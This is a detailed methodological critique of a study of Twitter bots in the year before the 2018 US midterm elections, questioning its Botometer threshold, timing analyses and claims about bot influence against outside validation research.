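# "Down the Bot Hole": Luca Luceri's one-year study of bots on Twitter before the 2018 US midterms

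## The study, its data and how it decided which accounts were bots

*Down the bot hole* is a study of automated accounts on Twitter (now X) in roughly the year before the US midterm elections of 6 November 2018. Midterms fall halfway through a president's four-year term, and in 2018 voters filled all 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 35 of the 100 in the Senate. Luca Luceri, Felipe Cardoso and Silvia Giordano, of the University of Applied Sciences and Arts of Southern Switzerland, posted the study as a preprint on 29 October 2020. The journal First Monday published it in 2021 (volume 26, issue 3), with minor wording changes in the abstract.

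On Twitter a user could write a new message (an original tweet), share someone else's message with their followers (a retweet) or answer one (a reply). A bot is an account that uses software to do some or all of this. Many bots are harmless. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) mentions one that imitates Big Ben by tweeting every hour. Researchers worry about bots that pass for people and make a candidate or a rumour look more popular than it is.

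Luceri and colleagues asked how bots tweeted, retweeted and replied over the year, and when they joined the discussion of the midterms. The researchers also asked whether hyperactive accounts, those averaging more than one tweet a day, played a pivotal role in broadcasting political messages, and how bots and people interacted.

The preprint appeared five days before the presidential election of 3 November 2020, which the authors call "a global testing ground for our democracy". They searched a collection of tweets about that election for the accounts from their 2018 study and found that 582,349 of them, or 62 percent, had been active there by mid-October. They were alarmed that some 93,000 of these were bots. They do not make a less alarming comparison from the same table, which shows that about half of the bots had come back, against 64 percent of the accounts labelled human.

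### From 171 million tweets to 98 million

The study used tweets with midterm-related keywords and hashtags that researchers at George Washington University had collected from December 2017 to December 2018. Twitter's rules let them publish only the tweets' identification numbers, 171,248,476 in total. Other researchers have to send these numbers to Twitter to retrieve the tweets that are still online. Luceri and colleagues did this in December 2019 and recovered 74 percent, a little over 126 million tweets.

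The researchers then chose to keep only tweets by accounts they already knew from an earlier collection, so that they could compare the new results with their old ones. *Red Bots Do It Better* (Luceri, Deb and colleagues, 2019) describes that collection, which ran from 6 October to 19 November 2018 and gathered tweets containing any of five keywords ("elections", "midterm", "midtermelections", "2018midterms" and "2018midtermelections"). After removing duplicates, tweets in languages other than English and off-topic tweets about an election in Cameroon or college midterm exams, the researchers had nearly 2.6 million tweets from 997,406 users. Of those users, 943,126 appeared in the George Washington data. They accounted for 98,123,612 tweets, or 57 percent of those the university had listed.

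The accounts that dropped out were not a random lot. Some had vanished by December 2019, because the owner had deleted the account or Twitter had suspended it. Twitter suspends accounts for many reasons, automation among them, so the most blatant bots of 2018 are probably the ones the data represent worst. The scoring tool had the same blind spot. In the earlier collection it returned no score for 35,029 users, and Twitter turned out to have suspended 99.4 percent of them. (The preprint does list 38,164 suspended accounts, but it gives their status as of October 2020. Most of them presumably lost their accounts after the authors had retrieved the tweets.)

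The data have a second gap because the study included an account only if it posted in the earlier collection, between 6 October and 19 November 2018, or if somebody in that collection retweeted or replied to it. Accounts that argued about the midterms from January to August and then went quiet are missing, whether people or programs ran them. The "early" accounts in the data are only those that lasted until the autumn, so the data cannot be used to count the bots that came and went before then.

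### Botometer and the 0.3 threshold

Luceri and colleagues had 943,126 accounts, too many to sort by hand, so they used Botometer, a free machine-learning tool from Indiana University that rated how bot-like a Twitter account was. Their version, Botometer v3, was released in May 2018. According to Yang and colleagues, who built it, Botometer v3 first turned an account into 1,209 numbers, or features. These fell into six families: the user's profile, the user's friends on the site, the network of retweets and mentions, the timing of posts, the language of the tweets and their sentiment. The features then went into a random forest, a large set of decision trees fitted to example accounts already labelled "bot" or "human". The raw score was the share of trees that classed the account as a bot.

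Users kept misreading a raw score of 0.3 as a 30 percent chance that the account was a bot. Version 3 therefore added a formula, called a calibration, that converted the raw score into one that behaved like a probability. The calibration assumed that about half of all accounts are bots, as in the training examples.

The preprint gives no cutoff for separating bots from humans. For its labels it cites earlier papers, including Deb, Luceri and colleagues (2019), *Perils and Challenges of Social Media and Election Manipulation Analysis*. That paper and *Red Bots Do It Better* both count an account as a bot if its score is above 0.3. Previous studies had used 0.5. The researchers lowered the cutoff because, they argued, 0.3 on the recalibrated scale was as sensitive as 0.5 had been in older versions, and because bots had become more sophisticated. By this rule, 184,545 accounts were bots, which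 made up 19.6 percent of the accounts and posted 43.2 percent of the tweets. A "bot" in the study's results is therefore an account that scored above 0.3, which is much weaker than showing that the account was automated.

Yang and colleagues note that the natural threshold for a well-calibrated score is 0.5. Below that, by Botometer's own estimate, the account more likely belongs to a person. If 0.3 on the new scale matches 0.5 on the old one, the old threshold probably labeled too many accounts as bots.

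The true share of bots on Twitter also matters, because people far outnumber them. Yang and colleagues warn that ignoring this leads to overcounting bots. They added a second figure to Botometer v3, the "complete automation probability", which assumes that 15 percent of accounts are bots. None of these papers calculates the effect for the 0.3 threshold, but it can be estimated roughly. If bots and humans are equally common, a calibrated score of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7 that the account is a bot. With 15 bots for every 85 humans, those odds are multiplied by 15/85, which gives about 0.076 to 1, or a 7 percent chance. The account would need a score of 0.85 to have an even chance of being a bot.

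This calculation concerns accounts right at the threshold, and many of the 184,545 must have scored higher. The 15 percent is also uncertain, since it comes from an earlier version of Botometer, and political discussions may attract more bots than Twitter as a whole. Still, accounts near the threshold were not rare. In the earlier collection, the scores have peaks around 0.3, so a modest shift in the threshold could have changed the labels of many accounts.

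In their supplement, Luceri and colleagues offer one check of the labels, comparing the Botometer scores of the 38,000 suspended accounts with those of 22,700 verified accounts, whose owners' identity Twitter had confirmed. About 80 percent of the verified accounts scored below 0.15, while more than half of the suspended ones scored above it, and a rank test showed that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. Luceri and colleagues take this as support for the classification, and it is some support, since the scores do differ between the two groups. But 0.15 is only half the threshold that the study uses, and they do not give the share of either group above 0.3. With tens of thousands of accounts in each group, even a slight difference would be statistically significant. Verified accounts are also easy for Botometer to classify, because its training examples included nearly 6,000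 celebrity accounts labelled human.

### What outside tests found

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested the same version of Botometer on accounts they mostly knew to be human or bot. They used members of the German parliament and the US Congress as the humans, and accounts that mostly identified themselves as bots as the bots. They also included a hand-labelled set of humans and bots from Botometer's makers, for a total of 4,134 accounts. A script collected every account's score daily for three months in the spring of 2019.

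Botometer was decent at ranking accounts. When a bot and a human were drawn at random from the pool, the bot had the higher score 85 percent of the time, and 93 percent of the time when the humans were US politicians. Botometer was much worse at counting bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser reweighted their data so that 15 percent of the accounts were bots, and applied a cut-off of 0.76 that an earlier German study had used. Of the accounts above the cut-off, 41 percent were people, and about 80 percent of the bots fell below it. Scores also changed over time. During the three months, 27 percent of the newly collected bots crossed 0.76 at least once, compared with only 0.6 percent of the US politicians.

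The midterm study's cut-off of 0.3 catches more of the bots than 0.76 does, but it would normally also mislabel a larger share of people as bots. However, the midterm tweets are about US politics and the accounts come from an English-language collection, which is where Botometer did best. Most of the politicians it wrongly rated as bots had hardly been tweeting, and that sort of error should be less common among accounts that researchers found through their tweets.

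Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) reached a harsher verdict in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, after checking flagged accounts one at a time. Their first sample came from the followers of seven German political parties. With a threshold of 0.76, Botometer flagged 270,572 of 521,991 accounts. They checked every 2,500th flagged account, 109 in all, and found no bots. More than a fifth of the 109 had tweeted exactly once.

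The second sample came from a study of tweets about vaccines that had used a threshold of 0.5. The researchers shared their list of 197,971 supposed bots, and Gallwitz and Kreil picked 132. Of these, 11 had since disappeared, and Gallwitz and Kreil found no malicious bots posing as people among the remaining 121. They judged 116 to be people or organisations with no sign of automation, including a trauma surgeon and a Wisconsin farming newspaper. The other five used software for harmless purposes, such as posting Dutch research jobs or retweeting a hashtag about green energy.

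Neither sample concerns the midterms, and an election may attract manipulators whom German party accounts do not. Finding no malicious bots among 121 accounts also does not prove that there were none. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, that result is compatible with a rate of up to about 2.5 percent, or nearly 5,000 malicious bots on the full vaccine list. The 11 missing accounts could also have been the worst offenders. The 116 errors are hard to explain away, because both samples used stricter thresholds than 0.3, and the vaccine accounts, like those in the midterm study, came from people tweeting on a topic. If errors on that scale were at all typical, a large part of the 184,545 accounts would be human.

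Gallwitz and Kreil also object to counting bots with a threshold at all, because a lower threshold flags more accounts and researchers pick one that fits the number of bots they expect. Evidence from the midterms partly supports this. Schuchard and Crooks (2021), in *Insights into elections*, collected 43.5 million tweets by 3.2 million accounts in the four weeks before the vote and ran Botometer on the accounts with a threshold of 0.8. It flagged 3.8 percent of them, against the 19.6 percent of Luceri and colleagues. The two collections used different keywords, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap, but it surely explains much of it.

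Schuchard and Crooks ran two other detectors, Bot-hunter and DeBot, on the same tweets. Bot-hunter works much like Botometer, while DeBot looks for accounts that act in sync. Together, the three detectors flagged 254,492 accounts, including only eight that all three flagged.

That number is less damning than it sounds, because DeBot flagged only 20,605 accounts, which caps the possible agreement, and it searches for a particular kind of bot. Comparing Botometer and Bot-hunter is more informative because they are similar tools. They had 16,565 flagged accounts in common, about one in seven of those that Botometer flagged. Schuchard and Crooks conclude that different detectors find different kinds of bots and that researchers should combine them. Another possible explanation is that the detectors make many errors, and different ones. The overlap figures alone do not settle which explanation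 is right, but either way, a single tool's list poorly represents the bots in a discussion.

### Findings that the labels partly build in

Even if most of the labels were correct, some results would still need care. Botometer's features include an account's creation date and tweeting rate, and Yang and colleagues added features to version 3 that combine the two. Luceri and colleagues report that bots posted about three times as many tweets per account as humans and tended to be newer. These differences partly reflect the labelling method, because Botometer used tweeting rate and account age to help decide which accounts were bots.

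The same worry applies to retweeting. Yang, Varol and colleagues' (2024) handbook chapter on detection, *Social Bots*, lists the ratio of tweets to retweets among the most useful features for spotting fake followers. Fake followers are one of several types of bot that a later version of Botometer looked for.

It is unclear how much of each finding is circular. The bot detector uses over a thousand features, so creation date and tweet rate may carry little weight for most accounts. But they seem to matter a great deal for some, since Gallwitz and Kreil found that any newly created account with a single tweet got a bot score close to the maximum. Such mistakes would label ordinary newcomers as bots, most often when an election brings new people to Twitter.

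### The reply from bot researchers

Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) answer the critics at length in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. A revised version appeared in Social Science Computer Review in September 2025. Two of its six authors, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, helped build Botometer.

They object first to how Gallwitz and Kreil define a bot. Under their own definition, which Botometer shares, a partly automated account is a bot, but Gallwitz and Kreil counted some accounts that automatically post news headlines or copy posts from other apps as human. They also complain that Gallwitz and Kreil tested Botometer on public figures, who are not typical users, and declared a whole field "fundamentally flawed" after examining one detector.

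The last complaint is fair, since there are dozens of other methods, and some look for coordinated groups instead of scoring single accounts. But it does little to defend *Down the bot hole*, which depends on that one detector. The complaint about public figures applies to other tests that Gallwitz and Kreil ran, such as those on members of Congress and Nobel laureates, and does not affect the 109 and the 121. The point about definitions would change how a few accounts are classified. In the German sample, Gallwitz and Kreil themselves describe a local party branch that cross-posted from Facebook and several people whose phone games had tweeted for them. But a change of definition would not turn the 116 vaccine accounts without signs of automation into bots.

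The two camps' advice to researchers is more similar than their tone suggests. Cresci and colleagues recommend checking a subset of a detector's results by hand and preferring continuous scores to a yes-or-no label. In their 2024 chapter, Yang and colleagues call it tempting but problematic to split accounts at an arbitrary threshold. They prefer to compare whole distributions of scores or, if a study needs two classes, to repeat the analysis at several thresholds. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser distrust even the distributions, because these can differ considerably between groups made up entirely of humans, and trust hand-checking instead.

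Luceri and colleagues report their results using a single set of labels and don't describe checking any by hand. Deb, Luceri and colleagues don't describe a hand check either in the paper that the preprint cites for the labels. If someone who knew Twitter well had read a random sample of a few hundred of the 184,545 accounts, we would have a much better idea of how many were automated. Such a check is harder now because Twitter ended researchers' free access to its data after Elon Musk bought the company.

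## When the bots posted and when they appeared

Before the one-year study, some of the same researchers had followed almost 245,000 accounts that discussed both the 2016 presidential election and the 2018 midterms, and classed about 31,000 of them as bots (Luceri, Deb and colleagues, 2019, *Evolution of bot and human behavior during elections*). In 2016 the bots and the humans left different intervals between their posts, but by 2018 that difference had disappeared. In 2016 a single bot would also post the same text repeatedly, while in 2018 several bots would each post it. The researchers took these changes to mean that bots had changed their behaviour to mimic humans and avoid detection.

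Spreading a text over several accounts looks like evasion, since no single account then stands out. People also post identical texts, though, for instance by pressing the share button under a news article. The comparison includes only accounts that lasted from one election to the next, so it leaves out any bots that Twitter removed in between.

Bots plausibly change over the years. In *Bots Don't Sit Still*, Alzahrani, Beale and Hendley (2025) studied tweets from 2009 to 2020 by 2,615 accounts that earlier researchers had identified as promotional bots. All ten behaviours they measured, such as replying and using hashtags, changed over time. But those bots mostly advertised things, and a change in behaviour does not show whether the operators were trying to make them look human.

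### Weekly activity

Luceri and colleagues tracked bot and human activity week by week for a year. Humans posted more in total than bots every week, and both groups posted more as the election approached, peaking in election week. The researchers then correlated the weekly numbers of bot and human tweets, separately for original tweets, retweets and replies. All three correlations were above 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They read this as a sign that bots "strategically attempted to mimic" humans from the start. Cardoso, Luceri and Giordano (2020) had already drawn the same conclusion about the same election in *Digital Weapons in Social Media Manipulation Campaigns*.

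The correlation between bot and human activity is weak evidence that the bots imitated people, because almost any two groups discussing the same election would show one. A primary or a scandal gives everyone something to tweet about in the same week. Bot activity would rise and fall with human activity even if nobody had planned its timing, since 81 percent of the bots' posts were retweets, and a program that retweets a certain hashtag has more to retweet when people use it more. A single very busy week, such as election week, also raises the correlation, and any gap in the data collection would too, because it would lower both counts at once. If many of the "bots" were really people, as outside tests of Botometer suggest, the study was partly comparing people with other people.

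A control would have helped, such as the correlation between two random halves of the human accounts, or between people who used Republican hashtags and people who used Democratic ones. If these correlations also reached 0.97, the figure for bots would need no special explanation. Weekly totals are also too coarse to show whether an account behaves like a person, because a bot that posts all night can have the same busy and quiet weeks as someone who sleeps. The intervals between posts, which the 2019 comparison used, are a better test.

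### The steady arrival of new bots

Luceri and colleagues counted how many accounts tweeted at least once each week and how many appeared in the data for the first time. The number of active bots rose slowly and fairly steadily over the year, while the number of active humans fluctuated. New bots appeared at a nearly constant weekly rate, except for peaks at the start of the data and around the election. The researchers suspect that operators added bots cautiously, on a schedule, to avoid notice.

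Much of the steadiness could come from the graphs, which show raw counts, because the data contain about four humans for every bot. If an event doubled weekly arrivals in both groups, from 12,000 to 24,000 humans and from 3,000 to 6,000 bots, the human line would rise by 12,000 and the bot line by only 3,000, even though both groups had reacted equally strongly. Dividing each week's arrivals by the group's own average would make the comparison fair. Luceri and colleagues don't do this, and they give no other measure of how much the weekly numbers varied.

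The graphs in "Down the Bot Hole" suggest that how steady the ordinary bots' activity looks depends on the scale. The paper defines ordinary accounts as those that posted more than once but weren't hyperactive. When it plots ordinary bots next to ordinary humans, who outnumber them five to one, it describes the bots' activity as controlled and stationary. When it plots the same bots next to hyperactive bots, it describes their activity as less stationary, with a pronounced rise in the month before the election. Among hyperactive accounts, the paper found that the 32,000 bots and 52,000 humans appeared in similar patterns.

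The bots' share of all new arrivals avoids the problem of scale. Luceri and colleagues give the numbers for the beginning and the end of the year, and subtracting these from the totals gives the rest. (The middle row therefore also includes any accounts that first appeared after the election period.)

| First seen in the data | Bots | Humans | Bots' share of arrivals | Tweets per bot | Tweets per human |
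|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By mid-February 2018 | 60,000 | 260,000 | 19% | 570 | 173 |
| In between | 100,000 | 414,000 | 19% | 80 | 26 |
| Early October to the week after the election | 24,600 | 85,000 | 22% | 6.4 | 2.5 |

Bots made up 19.6 percent of all accounts in the study, and their share of new accounts stayed close to that throughout. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found a similar average, about 20 percent, in a study of over 200 million social media users across seven world events. During the election period, Luceri's study counted some 3,000 more bots among the new accounts than the roughly 21,400 expected at 19.6 percent. These 3,000 could be bots deployed for the election, but they could also be new users whom Botometer misclassified as bots.

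The last two columns show that early bots posted 3.3 times as many tweets per account as early humans, while for the election arrivals the ratio was only about 2.6. Luceri and colleagues suggest that the late bots were holding back. But an account has to post at least once to be in the data, and when most accounts post only a few times, this minimum pushes the ratio towards one. Without each account's first tweet, the late bots averaged about 5.5 tweets and the late humans about 1.5, a ratio of 3.7. This is higher than for the early accounts, so there is no longer any sign that the late bots were holding back.

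### Why so many accounts appeared at the start

About a third of the bots, 60,000 accounts, had appeared by mid-February. Luceri and colleagues call them "old bots", but "early bots" is clearer because the label refers to when they were first seen, not to the age of the account. They posted 34.2 million tweets, 35 percent of all tweets in the study. Together with the human accounts that had appeared by then, they posted 80 percent. The researchers found it alarming that so many bots were pushing midterm content "even one year prior to the election".

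Mid-February was less than nine months before the election, and the data may not go back much further. Luceri and colleagues write that the collection ran from December 2017 to December 2018. Documenting the Now, which runs an online catalogue of tweet datasets, lists a collection with exactly the same number of tweets but dates it from 22 January 2018 to 3 January 2019. If the catalogue is right, the "early" accounts are those that appeared in the first three and a half weeks of the collection.

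Some tweets could still be older than the collection. The catalogue entry for a similar dataset on the 2020 election, from Documenting the Now (2021), lists two methods: collecting tweets as people posted them, and downloading candidates' past tweets. The second method could go back up to 3,200 tweets per account, according to the reporters' notes to BuzzFeed News' *All The President's Tweets* (2018). The 2018 collection also included candidates' tweets, so it may have picked up some from 2017 this way. But this would add old tweets only from candidates, who were far too few to account for 320,000 early arrivals. Neither the preprint nor the catalogue explains the difference in dates.

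With either starting date, the peak at the beginning is weak evidence of when bots joined the debate. Luceri and colleagues count an account as new when it first appears in their data, so on the first day of a collection every account is new, including those that have been tweeting about politics for years. One would expect many new accounts, human and bot, when the collection starts. The researchers describe two peaks, and if some of the keyword searches started later than others, each start could have produced its own peak.

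The same effect helps explain why the early accounts posted so much. The early bots averaged 570 tweets, or roughly 12 a week, and an account that active would almost certainly show up in the first week or two. An account that posts about the midterms once every two months, at random times, has about a two-in-three chance of going unseen between 22 January and mid-February, even if it was there all along. The heaviest posters therefore fall into the early group automatically, while occasional posters show up over the following months and look like new arrivals. Such accounts probably make up some of the "constant number" of new bots each week.

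Tens of thousands of accounts labelled as bots were tweeting about the midterms by February, but an account may have entered the discussion before it was first seen in the data. To find out when it entered, the researchers would have needed its earlier tweets, or at least a few months of data used only to identify accounts that were already active. The early bots may still have been harmful, and new ones may still have been added later.

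### Early bots and election bots

Luceri and colleagues compare the early bots with the 24,600 that first appeared between early October and the week after the election, which they call election bots. The election bots posted about 158,000 tweets, less than half a percent of what the early bots posted. Original tweets made up 25 percent of the election bots' posts, compared with 13 percent of the early bots', while retweets made up 70 percent, compared with 83 percent. The difference was larger among ordinary bots, with original tweets at 37 percent for election bots and 16 percent for early bots, and retweets at 58 and 80 percent. Bots that appeared after the early bots but before the election bots fell between the two groups.

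The researchers infer that operators gave the later bots a different job, and that more and more bots built to write original content joined as the election approached. They support the comparison with t-tests, which estimate how likely a difference this large would be by chance, and get very strong results. However, the tests appear to treat every tweet as a separate observation. One of them has 28 million degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent observations), although the two groups together contain fewer than 85,000 accounts. Tweets from one account are not independent, because an account that mostly retweets will keep retweeting. A few very active accounts can therefore shift the percentages, and the tests greatly overstate how certain the result is.

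Still, a gap between 16 and 37 percent is large and may well be real. Luceri and colleagues give no such table for humans, which is a harder problem. Someone who tweets about politics only around an election may write "just voted" and then stop, while people who tweet about it all year may mostly share others' posts. If humans who arrived in October also wrote more original tweets than those who arrived in January, the pattern would reflect the difference between casual and committed users, and there would be no need to suppose that anyone had given the bots new tasks.

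Original tweets made up 25 percent of the election bots' posts, compared with 18 percent for all humans in the study. Retweets made up 70 percent of the election bots' posts and 74 percent of humans' posts. The bots' operators may have built more sophisticated bots, or many of the accounts classified as election bots may have belonged to ordinary people who had recently joined the conversation. Comparing both groups of bots with humans who arrived at the same time, using only tweets from the same weeks, would help to separate these explanations.

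The shift made little difference to the total number of original tweets. A quarter of the election bots' posts were original, or about 40,000 tweets, less than 1 percent of the 5.7 million original tweets that all bots posted over the year. The early bots retweeted heavily but still wrote well over 4 million.

### When the accounts were created

An account's creation date does not depend on when the data collection began, so it is better evidence of whether someone made bots for the election. About 80 percent of the bots were created before 2018, 10 percent in the first half of 2018 and 10 percent from July to November. Luceri and colleagues also point out peaks in bot creation in 2009, in 2017 and just before the midterms.

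The last peak is the most suggestive. It includes ten percent of the bots, about 18,500 accounts. The researchers report that bots created from July to November outnumbered humans created in those months, so fewer than 2.5 percent of the human accounts can have been that new. But Botometer uses account age when it scores accounts, so some of this difference results from the scoring itself. First Draft's *How to spot a bot (or not)*, a guide for journalists, lists a recent creation date among indicators that might suggest automation but do not prove it. People also open accounts because they are interested in an election.

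*Bots, Elections, and Controversies* (2023), a study of Brazil, has a similar difficulty, although it does not use a fixed cutoff between bots and humans. It tracks the average daily bot score in Brazilian political tweets, which rose over a long period, with peaks in the days after the 2022 election. The scores had already surged in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, so elections are not the only events that raise them. More bots would raise the average, but so would a wave of new users if the scoring tool mistakes them for bots.

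Luceri and colleagues write in their conclusion that the bots created from July to November posted more original content. Their tables don't show this, because they sort bots by when they first appeared in the data, and an account that first appeared in October 2018 could be ten years old. Some of the election bots were surely new accounts, but the preprint does not give the number.

The preprint also probably swaps the average account ages of bots and humans, measured from an account's creation to its first tweet in the data. The researchers write that bots were significantly younger than humans, but they give averages of 1,963.8 days for bots and 1,313.3 for humans. The medians, 994 days for bots and 2,108 for humans, agree with the text. If the printed average for humans were correct, half of the human accounts would have been at least 2,108 days old while the other half averaged 519 days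 at most, which would be a strange split. If the medians are right, half of the bots had existed for at least 2.7 years before their first midterm tweet in the data, so most were probably not created for the 2018 election.

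## How the bots amplified content and how people responded

Whenever they joined the discussion, the bots mostly shared what others had written, and 81 percent of their posts were retweets. Luceri and colleagues argue that retweeting suits bots because it is easy to automate, whereas writing or answering a tweet takes more advanced language software. They also warn that mass retweeting can create an illusion of consensus.

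Retweets made up 74 percent of humans' posts, nearly as large a share as for bots, so this share does little to distinguish the two. They differed more in volume. Dividing the paper's totals by the number of accounts gives 177 retweets per bot and 52 per human. The bots were a fifth of the accounts but produced 45 percent of the retweets. They also averaged more original tweets (31 against 13) and replies (10 against 5) than humans.

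### Hyperactive accounts

Most of the bots' extra volume came from the small group of hyperactive accounts. To find these, Luceri and colleagues calculated how often each account tweeted:

daily tweet frequency = number of tweets ÷ active days

Active days are the days between an account's first and last tweet in the dataset. An account is hyperactive if it has more than one active day and averages more than one tweet per active day. An account that posts three tweets over two days and then stops qualifies, with an average of 1.5, while an account with 300 tweets over 320 days does not, with an average of 0.94. But short bursts were probably uncommon among the hyperactive accounts, because requiring more active days barely changed how many accounts qualified.

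The 83,701 hyperactive accounts were 8.9 percent of all accounts and posted 72 percent of the tweets. Of these, 31,772 were bots, which posted 38 percent of all tweets, and about 52,000 were humans, who posted 34 percent. The most prolific were some 19,000 hyperactive bots that first appeared by mid-February. They made up 2 percent of all accounts and posted 30.6 million tweets, or 31 percent of the total.

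Among accounts that were not hyperactive, bots posted only slightly more than humans, averaging 44 tweets to 38, according to the totals in the paper's supplement. Overall, bots posted three times as much as humans, mainly because 17 percent of bots were hyperactive, compared with 7 percent of humans, and hyperactive bots posted nearly twice as much as hyperactive humans.

The hyperactive bots may not have needed software to post as much as they did. The 19,000 early hyperactive bots averaged about 1,600 tweets each, or between four and five a day. They surely tweeted about other things too, but people can keep up a much faster pace. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, studied 664,391 registered US voters on the site during the 2020 election and found that 2,107 of them, the "supersharers", posted 80 percent of the links to fake news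 sites. The average supersharer posted about 16 links to political news a day.

The researchers looked for signs of automation by combining Botometer with hand-labelling, examining posting times, and checking which apps the accounts used. They put the share of bots at no more than 7.1 percent and concluded that most supersharers were probably retweeting repeatedly by hand. Retweets made up 75 percent of the average supersharer's posts, compared with 33 percent across the whole panel. Because the panel consisted of accounts matched to voter records, it would have left out most bots with invented identities. We therefore can't use it to work out how many of the 19,000 were people, but it shows that people can produce this volume.

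About 84 percent of the early hyperactive bots were still active in the 2020 election discussion, compared with 81 percent of early hyperactive humans. These accounts may have been bots that were good at avoiding suspension, or people with a lasting interest in politics.

### QAnon tweets

QAnon is a conspiracy theory that grew out of anonymous online posts in late 2017. Its followers believed that Donald Trump was secretly fighting a ring of child abusers in politics, business and the media. Luceri and colleagues searched their data for 21 hashtags, including #qanon, #pizzagate and #wwg1wga (short for the slogan "where we go one, we go all"). They found 1.6 million tweets, under 2 percent of the dataset. Hyperactive accounts were involved in 90 percent of these, and hyperactive bots posted 62 percent.

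Hyperactive bots posted 38 percent of all tweets, but their share of QAnon tweets was about 1.6 times as large. Hyperactive humans posted 34 percent of all tweets and 28 percent of QAnon tweets, so heavy posting alone doesn't explain the bots' larger share. Still, only about 2.7 percent of the hyperactive bots' tweets carried a QAnon hashtag, compared with 1.3 percent for hyperactive humans.

The hashtag list is a rough way to identify QAnon content, because people use #q and #wakeupamerica for other purposes, and critics of QAnon use #qanon too. If very active conservative accounts used #wakeupamerica as a general slogan, the list would overstate their part in spreading the theory. Counts for each hashtag would settle this, but the paper gives only the total. *Red Bots Do It Better*, also by Luceri and colleagues, provides some evidence that conservative bots did help spread the theory.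 #QAnon and #WWG1WGA were among the 20 hashtags those bots used most in the six weeks around the election, excluding general ones such as #Trump.

None of this shows who ran the accounts. An operator could have programmed them to spread QAnon, or devoted believers could have retweeted so much that Botometer classified them as bots.

### Whom people retweeted and answered

Just over a third of the humans' retweets shared content from bots. Luceri and colleagues call this alarming and suggest that people are poor at recognising inaccurate sources. But they did not check whether the retweeted posts were accurate, and a post from a bot can be true.

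The share of people's retweets that were of bot content, about a third, is also less alarming given how much the bots wrote. According to the paper's table of activities, bots wrote 5.7 million of the 15.3 million original tweets, or 37 percent. If people had picked tweets to share without caring who wrote them, about 37 percent of their retweets would have been of bot content. The actual share was probably slightly lower, since the paper's other percentages imply about 34 percent. By this measure, people showed little preference for or against bot content.

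By contrast, only about 12 percent of human replies went to bots, about a third of the 37 percent benchmark. People can also reply to replies, but counting replies along with original tweets lowers the benchmark only to 36 percent.

The bots' retweets were split evenly between bot and human content, which Luceri and colleagues read as a possible strategy to engage humans and win their endorsement. But bots wrote only 37 percent of the original tweets, so they retweeted other bots more than they would have by choosing tweets at random. They might have been working together, or they might have been strongly partisan accounts sharing each other's posts.

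This calculation, which is not in the paper, has several weaknesses. It treats all original tweets as equally visible, although a tweet from an account with a million followers is far more likely to be shared than one from an account with fifty. If bots had smaller audiences than humans, people who saw their tweets may have shared them more readily than tweets from humans. People may also have retweeted posts from outside the dataset. Nearly 5 million tweets in the study fall into none of the three categories, perhaps because they were quote tweets, which share a post with a comment added. And if many of the "bots" were really people, that would help explain why others retweeted them like people.

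Luceri and colleagues suspect that the bots got so few replies because they could start conversations but were not sophisticated enough to draw humans into them. Another possibility is that people mostly reply to politicians, journalists and celebrities, whose accounts Botometer tends to score as human. Comparing replies to bots and humans with similar numbers of followers would help separate the two explanations.

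Ferrara (2019), in *Bots, elections, and social media*, reports a similar pattern in the 2016 presidential election. Humans retweeted bots and other humans at about the same rate but replied far more to humans. But Stella, Cristoforetti and De Domenico (2019), in *Influence of augmented humans in online interactions during voting events*, found that bots received similar shares of human retweets (43 percent) and human replies (41 percent). They used a different detector, which may have classed different kinds of accounts as bots.

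### Conservative and liberal bots

The same question about volume applies to *Red Bots Do It Better*, which compared bots on the two political sides. Luceri and colleagues first sorted accounts by the news outlets they linked to, then used the retweet network to sort the rest. They measured the bots' success by retweet pervasiveness, the share of all human retweets that were of bot tweets. They calculated this and a similar rate for replies separately for each side.

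Conservative bots did better on both measures, and the researchers concluded that these bots' strategy was more effective. But conservative bots also posted more, with 7.4 tweets per account compared with 3.5 for liberal bots. The first column of figures below shows how much of each side's content came from bots, calculated from the paper's tweet counts.

| Side | Bots' share of all posts | Bots' share of human retweets | Bots' share of human replies |
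|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 43% | 25.6% | 15.5% |
| Liberal | 23% | 14.1% | 4.5% |

On both sides, the bots' share of human retweets was about 60 percent of their share of posts, so the conservative bots' advantage in retweets may come entirely from posting more. Their advantage in replies remains after adjusting for their share of posts, but it shrinks from more than threefold to less than twofold. The comparison is rough because the paper's post counts for each side include retweets and replies as well as original tweets.

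Another of the paper's measures gave a similar result. Humans retweeted 35.0 percent of conservative bots' tweets at least once, and 35.3 percent of liberal bots' tweets. The researchers note that posting a lot tends to lower this rate, so the conservative bots could still have had some advantage despite the similar rates.

### Bots at the core of the retweet network

Luceri and colleagues also examined bots' positions in the retweet network, which links two accounts if one retweeted the other. They used k-core decomposition, which repeatedly removes every account with fewer than k links. Suppose accounts A, B, C and D are all linked to one another, E is linked only to A and B, and F is linked only to A. With k set to 3, the method removes F, which has one link, and E, which has two. A, B, C and D remain as the 3-core because each still has three links.

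The method ranks accounts higher when their neighbours are also well connected. A celebrity whose thousand fans have no other links is not in the 2-core, because the fans are removed for having only one link each, which leaves the celebrity with none.

Luceri and colleagues raised k to 500 and tracked which accounts remained. The share of hyperactive bots grew with k, while the share of ordinary accounts fell. When the researchers grouped accounts by first appearance, early bots were the most deeply embedded. The share of bots that arrived later stayed almost steady, which the researchers take as a sign that some of them quickly gained "trust and reputation".

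That conclusion depends on which retweets count as links. The researchers do not say whether they counted retweets an account made, retweets it received or both. If they included retweets made, an account could collect hundreds of links by retweeting hundreds of others, even if nobody retweeted it. The early hyperactive bots averaged 1,600 posts, probably more than a thousand of them retweets, so many could have reached 500 links this way. An ordinary account, with about 40 posts, could reach 500 only if many others retweeted it. The innermost core would then contain the heaviest retweeters almost by definition, and accounts that arrived early would have had the most time to build links.

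There is some evidence that bots also received attention. In *Red Bots Do It Better*, conservative bots, on average, retweeted more accounts than any other group did, and more accounts retweeted them. But they also posted the most, which gave others more to retweet.

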